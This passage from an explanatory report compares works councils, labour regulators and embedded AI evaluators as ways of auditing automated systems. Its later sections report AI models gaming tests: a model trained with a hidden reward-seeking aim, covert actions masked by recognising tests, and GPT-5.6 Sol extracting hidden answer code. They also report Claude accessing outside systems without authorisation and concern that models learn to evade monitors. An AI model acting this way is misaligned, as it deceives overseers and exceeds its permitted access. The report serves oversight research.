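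The Hannover ruling concerned data protection law and does not remove a works council's right to co-determination. A council can demand limits that the law does not require, such as hourly team totals or a ban on comparing individuals. If the employer refuses, the arbitration body can weigh the same business needs again and reach a compromise, whereas a court reviewing a regulator's ban mostly decides whether the ban is lawful.

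### Which works council represents a courier

Workers must elect a works council before it can monitor a company's decision systems. Couriers in Kiel elected one in March 2023 at a delivery company that heise online's *Federal Labor Court* and the couriers' representatives identify as Lieferando. Eurofound's *Federal Labour Court (BAG) rulings* (2026) explains that the company divides its territory into "hub cities", which have offices, and "remote cities", which have only couriers. Kiel is a remote city. Coordinators in the Hamburg hub approve its couriers' holidays, revise their shifts and decide on warnings and dismissals, communicating with the couriers mainly through an app or by email.

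The couriers' representatives argued that the law should adapt to digital work and treat people with common interests in one area as a unit. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) rejected this argument in *7 ABR 26/24*, one of three related decisions of 28 January 2026. It held that an establishment needs its own management, and that even a dependent part of one needs someone on the employer's side who directs its workers with some independence. Without such a person, a council would not know whom to negotiate with. The judges also thought that "common interests" could change too easily to define a permanent unit. They left any change to the definition to parliament.

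The reasoning about management is stronger than it may seem to a courier who takes directions only from an app, because a works council needs to negotiate with a person who can change the rules. Kiel's couriers may still be represented despite the decision. The company maintains that they belong to the Hamburg unit, which has a works council, and a separate case on this is before a Hamburg court. If the company is right, the Hamburg council could demand information and negotiate over the app on their behalf.

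That would still be worse for the couriers, because someone in Hamburg may not know that the app sends Kiel's riders up a steep hill or that a restaurant there always hands over orders late. Candidates from a small remote city may also struggle to win seats on a council dominated by the hub.

In a statement published in The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026), the couriers' general works council said the Federal Labour Court had declared several elections invalid, including Kiel's. This is wrong about Kiel. The court overturned the lower court's order against that election because it was unclear whether the employee who filed the company's challenge had been authorised in time, and it sent that question back to the lower court. If he was not authorised in time, the 2023 election stands despite the mistake about the unit. This would make little practical difference,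 since Germany held its next regular works council elections in spring 2026.

Subcontracting could matter more, because a council at Lieferando would not represent another company's workers, even if they used the same app. The same statement accuses Lieferando of planning to transfer 2,000 jobs to subcontractors and falsely self-employed workers.

### France and Spain

A French employer must consult its works council before introducing new technology, including monitoring software. The council normally gives its opinion within one month, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

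French courts have begun to enforce the requirement to consult the works council before introducing AI tools. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools until the consultation ended, because employees were already using them in a "pilot phase" while the company was still consulting the council. The company described this as a trial, but the court held that it had begun to introduce the tools. Other French courts made similar orders later that year.

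These rulings stop a company from calling any launch a pilot and finishing the consultation once everyone depends on the software. Banning every trial would be a mistake, though, because a council needs some real experience of a tool to give a useful opinion. A company could test the tool on old data, or with a few volunteers whose results have no consequences, and show the council what happened. A suspension in France gives the council time to get better information, whereas a German council can withhold its agreement until it gets better terms.

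Spanish law gives workers' representatives the right to know the parameters and rules behind systems that affect working conditions, but not to block those systems. An agreement between the delivery company Just Eat and the unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021 went further and set up a joint body on algorithms. The unions can use it to ask why the system assigned fewer hours to a group of riders or what a new parameter does. Regular meetings also help them notice gradual changes that a single disclosure would miss. If the company supplies only general descriptions, though, the unions will learn little more than the law already entitles them to know.

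### Time, skill and access in practice

Any German workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, but fewer than one in ten does. Those that do tend to be large, so they employ roughly four in ten workers. Staff elsewhere can't use co-determination.

Finding time is a problem for works councils in smaller companies. Once an employer has 200 employees, it must release one council member from normal work full-time. The invented transport company, with 300 drivers, would have one such representative to handle everything from holiday disputes to software. With 150 drivers it would have none, although members can take paid time off when their duties require it. One trained person could realistically check logs every quarter, but probably couldn't read the release notes for 30 programs.

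The 2021 reform made it easier for works councils to get expert help, but only when a council knows that it is dealing with AI. Many of the workers UNI Europa surveyed could not tell whether their workplace used algorithmic management, and a council that doesn't know about a tool can't ask for an expert to examine it. If an employer withholds information it must provide under section 80(2), a court can order it to comply, according to Covington, but by then employees may have used the software for months.

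Some of the best evidence that works councils obtain real restrictions comes from a critic of the system. BVAU, an association of companies' employment lawyers, complained to the Bundestag that negotiations over software take immense effort and often end with the employer agreeing not to use any performance or behavioural data. This is a substantial concession to workers if employers keep to it. BVAU gave no figures, but it was arguing that the negotiations were wasteful, so it had little reason to exaggerate the councils' success.

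It is much less certain whether such agreements improve pay, health or job security. Companies that negotiate willingly may already have treated their staff better, so comparing them with other companies could exaggerate the effect. A company with several depots could get a fairer estimate by introducing an agreement at some of them first. If warnings then fell from 12 to 8 per 100 drivers at those depots and from 12 to 11 at the others, the agreement probably prevented about three warnings per 100 drivers. The works council would also need to check that managers had not replaced formal warnings with less visible penalties, such as worse shifts.

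### Delay and cost

Employers mainly object that co-determination is too slow and covers too much. In its position paper *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), the textile employers' association Südwesttextil proposes narrowing section 87(1) no. 6, exempting software below a threshold of significance and changing the rule on experts. Lieferando has lobbied for faster and more flexible procedures, according to its register entry *Betriebsverfassungsgesetz modernisieren und an das digitale Zeitalter anpassen* (2024).

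They have a point. German law sets no general deadline for these negotiations. Because almost every modern program records who used it and when, a company may have to negotiate over a calendar tool much as it would over a system that ranks drivers. Delay can also hurt employees if the software would have reduced accidents or paperwork.

The cost of an expert is easier to defend. If the expert in the transport company works for ten days at 1,500 euros a day, the company pays 15,000 euros, or 50 euros per driver. That is a lot for a calendar tool but reasonable for software that could affect people's jobs. An expert who notices that a score penalises drivers on city routes may also keep the company from training the wrong drivers.

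As a simpler solution, BVAU suggested that an employer make a binding declaration that it won't use a program to monitor performance or behaviour, after which the council's right to co-determination would lapse. This would save a lot of work when the employer is honest and knows its own software. But Foodinho gave the Garante assurances that its own records contradicted. A declaration also doesn't stop a later update from adding a new report.

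BVAU's idea would work better if the council could check the employer's declaration. A framework agreement could let an employer introduce a low-risk program immediately if it signs the declaration, switches off reports on individuals and gives the council access to the logs. If an update added such reports or a manager exported personal data, the employer would have to switch off that function and negotiate. The employer could then use calendar tools from the day it buys them, and the council could spend its time on systems that score people or influence their pay.

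## What carries over to other deployed AI systems

A works council that can read a program's logs has steadier access than most outsiders have had to advanced AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before its release, giving it questions or tasks and judging its output, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop Claude and ChatGPT respectively, began to let evaluators work inside the company. Like the Garante's inspectors at Foodinho, these evaluators depend on the company for most of their evidence, but unlike the inspectors, they are there because the company agreed to it.

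### METR at Anthropic

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and compared the team to the examiners that regulators station in banks. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

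A review that METR published five days after the announcement still followed older, weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and its methods of detecting misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

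Closer access produced more evidence, but much of it stayed secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

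Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives an example of how much a private version can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

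### OpenAI's narrower terms

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

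Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

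Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A similar rule in Milan would have made the Foodinho case harder, because the Garante did not need Foodinho's confirmation to publish an employee's admission that local staff did not understand the automatic emails.

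Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard for such assessments. The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier.

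### Contracts and legal powers

The Garante could inspect Foodinho because Article 58 of the GDPR gave it the power to demand access. Foodinho could not approve the inspectors, limit them to certain tables or decide what they published. An AI company that gives access by contract can do some or all of these things, and it can decline to renew the contract.

| Question | The Garante at Foodinho | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
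|---|---|---|---|
| What can the outsiders see? | The live system, databases and documents | Internal tools and information, with access similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and tests |
| Who chooses the sample? | The inspectors, though the company also supplied files of its own | METR, from the material open to its staff | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
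| Who may publish? | The Garante | METR, subject to redactions | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays |
| Who can order a change? | The Garante, with fines for refusal | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |
| What evidence do affected people hold? | Pay records, messages, phones and blocked accounts | Users' own conversations, but nothing from internal use | Users' own conversations, but nothing from internal use |

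The contracts have advantages too. METR interviewed people who build the models, whereas the Garante's decision reports no interviews with the Spanish engineers behind Glovo's software. Eleven weeks in an office also give evaluators time to learn what the records mean, and an authority with a legal power to enter can make little use of it if its staff don't know what to ask for.

Evaluators can also change a company's behaviour by persuasion. METR's staff asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section's argument did not adequately support its conclusion, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the review. Persuasion works while the company values the evaluator's good opinion, but the evaluator has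 no remedy if the company disagrees.

The biggest weakness is that the company decides what counts as confidential. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a regulator or court decides how much of an alleged trade secret the other side may see. METR could only describe what was missing, and no public authority ruled on whether each of Anthropic's redactions was necessary. Anthropic may have had good reasons for them, since details of training methods could help its competitors. An AI company could accept a ruling on its redactions and still keep its secrets if the contract required disputed passages to go to a regulator bound by professional secrecy.

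METR (2026) acknowledged this limit in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and therefore warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act provides some of the missing legal powers. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit or dismiss people, monitor and evaluate them, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The developer must document the system, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. For most such systems, the developer also checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor, as Nowik explains in *AI Auditing under Labour Law* (2025). Critics, including the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, saw this as a conflict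 of interest.

Employers must also assign oversight of the system to competent people with the authority to do it, inform workers and their representatives before putting it into use, and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for pay disputes. The four riders suing Foodinho in Milan were claiming wages from as far back as 2019.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test a high-risk system. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after checks based on the documents and data prove insufficient. This order makes sense when the documents are reliable. At Foodinho they often weren't, and an authority that found similar contradictions would have a strong argument for asking for the code.

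Under the original text of the EU's AI Act, the duties on high-risk systems applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, which would make them start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for workplace systems. An inspector who needs access in the meantime is safer relying on the GDPR or national law. The Act's ban on software that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Breaches of such bans carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

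The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Foodinho's excellence score. Inspectors may therefore have the most experience with a kind of system the Act doesn't cover.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Their developers must document them, but Nowik points out that the models need no formal conformity assessment before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model through direct access or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that refuse. METR lacks these powers at Anthropic, but has the advantage that its staff work alongside Anthropic's.

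### Finding out what a model aims at

Source code would settle many questions about Foodinho's score but reveal much less about a large AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that the developer set through training. In Florence, an inspector could tell what the company rewarded from the 45% weight given to deliveries. No single number in a large model has such a plain meaning, and the developer may not know what goals the model has learned.

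In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim, to test whether auditors could find it. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score highly on the automated scoring system used in its training, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams investigated without being told the aim. Three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

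The result supports wider access, but the experiment was small, with only four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the internals and the training data, so their success does not show how much each contributed. A real auditor also has a harder task, because nobody has planted one specific aim for them to find. At Foodinho, access to the database gave inspectors a comparable advantage, letting them explain the "rating" that outside researchers could not interpret.

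Test results are also harder to interpret when the model may recognise the test. Foodinho's software would treat an inspector's test account like any other unless somebody had programmed it to do otherwise. An AI model can work out from a task's wording or setting that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in 2025 while training models not to act covertly against their instructions. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also commented more often that it was probably in a test, and covert actions increased when the researchers removed such comments from its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

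METR faced a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate how long a software task could take a skilled person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

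| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, and it also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. It drew some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This complicates any order for a company to improve its results. At Foodinho, a fall in wrongful blocks would be good news as long as the records were complete, but a fall in detected deception by an advanced model could mean either that it is more honest or that it has become better at hiding.

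Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it, and has reported that this makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

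### Rare harms and missing witnesses

Foodinho blocked accounts so often that inspectors could have learned a lot about the usual reasons from a random sample of a few hundred blocks. But an advanced model's most serious failures may be so rare that a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An AI agent had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The omission was accidental as far as anyone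 knows, but like the filter in Foodinho's database query, it kept the search from finding cases in the records left out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four.

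Sampling the transcripts that the filter passed over would not rule out a large number of missed incidents either. If evaluators read 3,000 of them and found nothing, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident. With some 472 million transcripts left, there could still be hundreds of thousands of incidents. It would be better to hide invented incidents among the records and count how many the search finds. If it found 90 out of 100, evaluators would know that it missed about a tenth of incidents of that kind, but not how many it missed of a kind nobody had imagined.

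People outside an AI company can supply less of the evidence than riders can. A rider knows when an account has stopped working and can keep the email. The organisations whose systems Claude entered presumably had server logs, but they would have had to notice the intrusion and trace it to Anthropic. Anthropic says it has notified them all. Users could pool their conversations, as Uber drivers pooled their trip records, to study common problems such as bad advice or wrongly closed accounts. They could not learn anything this way about a model that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during such internal use.

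### Is algorithmic management a useful guide?

The case for learning from labour inspections is that they worked under difficult conditions. Despite Foodinho's objections and inconsistent answers, the Garante found several breaches, apparently without examining the source code, and ordered the company to change its practices.

A weighted score and a list of blocking rules may be too simple to be a guide to inspecting advanced AI. Inspectors knew what a correct calculation would look like. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. An official who copied the Foodinho inspection at an AI company might collect hundreds of accurate documents without learning anything about the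 main danger.

The objection is right about the model itself. Auditors can recalculate a score from its published weights and read the developer's aims from the formula, but they can do nothing equivalent with a large model. They should also not treat good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour elsewhere.

But safety also depends on what the company does. A developer may state that its monitors cover all internal use, that staff investigate every serious alert or that no single person can switch off a safeguard. These claims resemble Foodinho's claim that people decided on deactivations, and an outsider can test them without understanding the model's internals. Several labour inspection practices are useful for this.

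Outside evaluators should write the search themselves or at least see the full list of places where records exist. At an AI company, that list should include training, testing and internal use. Evaluators can compare the number of transcripts from each with the computing time the company used there, and ask about any that had activity but have few transcripts.

Auditors should also compare what the company tells different audiences. Foodinho's training slides contradicted its assurances, and the private version of Anthropic's report was less reassuring than the public one. Internal messages can also reveal such differences, which is a good reason to object to OpenAI's refusal to give its assessors access to Slack. Repeated visits would help too, because a company has to explain any change in its answers.

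Testing the reviewers carries over almost unchanged. Evaluators can put invented cases of dangerous behaviour into a company's monitoring system, measure how many reach a person and how long this takes, and check whether that person can stop the model. METR has run a monitor stress test with OpenAI, and the two have tentatively agreed on another, according to Mowshowitz. The company's managers would have to know about such a test, but the staff who review alerts should not know when it will happen.

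Records need protection from deletion before an inquiry begins. A court could not check how an old Foodinho incentive system had worked because the shift data had been deleted. An AI company that replaces a model every few months could create the same problem by deleting old versions. Evaluators should ask it to keep each version it has used, along with the transcripts of serious incidents and the monitoring rules in force at the time. Conversations with users contain personal data, so the company could keep them for less time unless a complaint or incident requires otherwise.

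None of these practices gives an evaluator the power to order a change. If an AI company's monitors missed half of the invented cases in a test, METR could publish the result, subject to redactions, and the company could keep using the model. A public authority could use the same evidence to require better monitoring by a certain date and then repeat the test with new cases.
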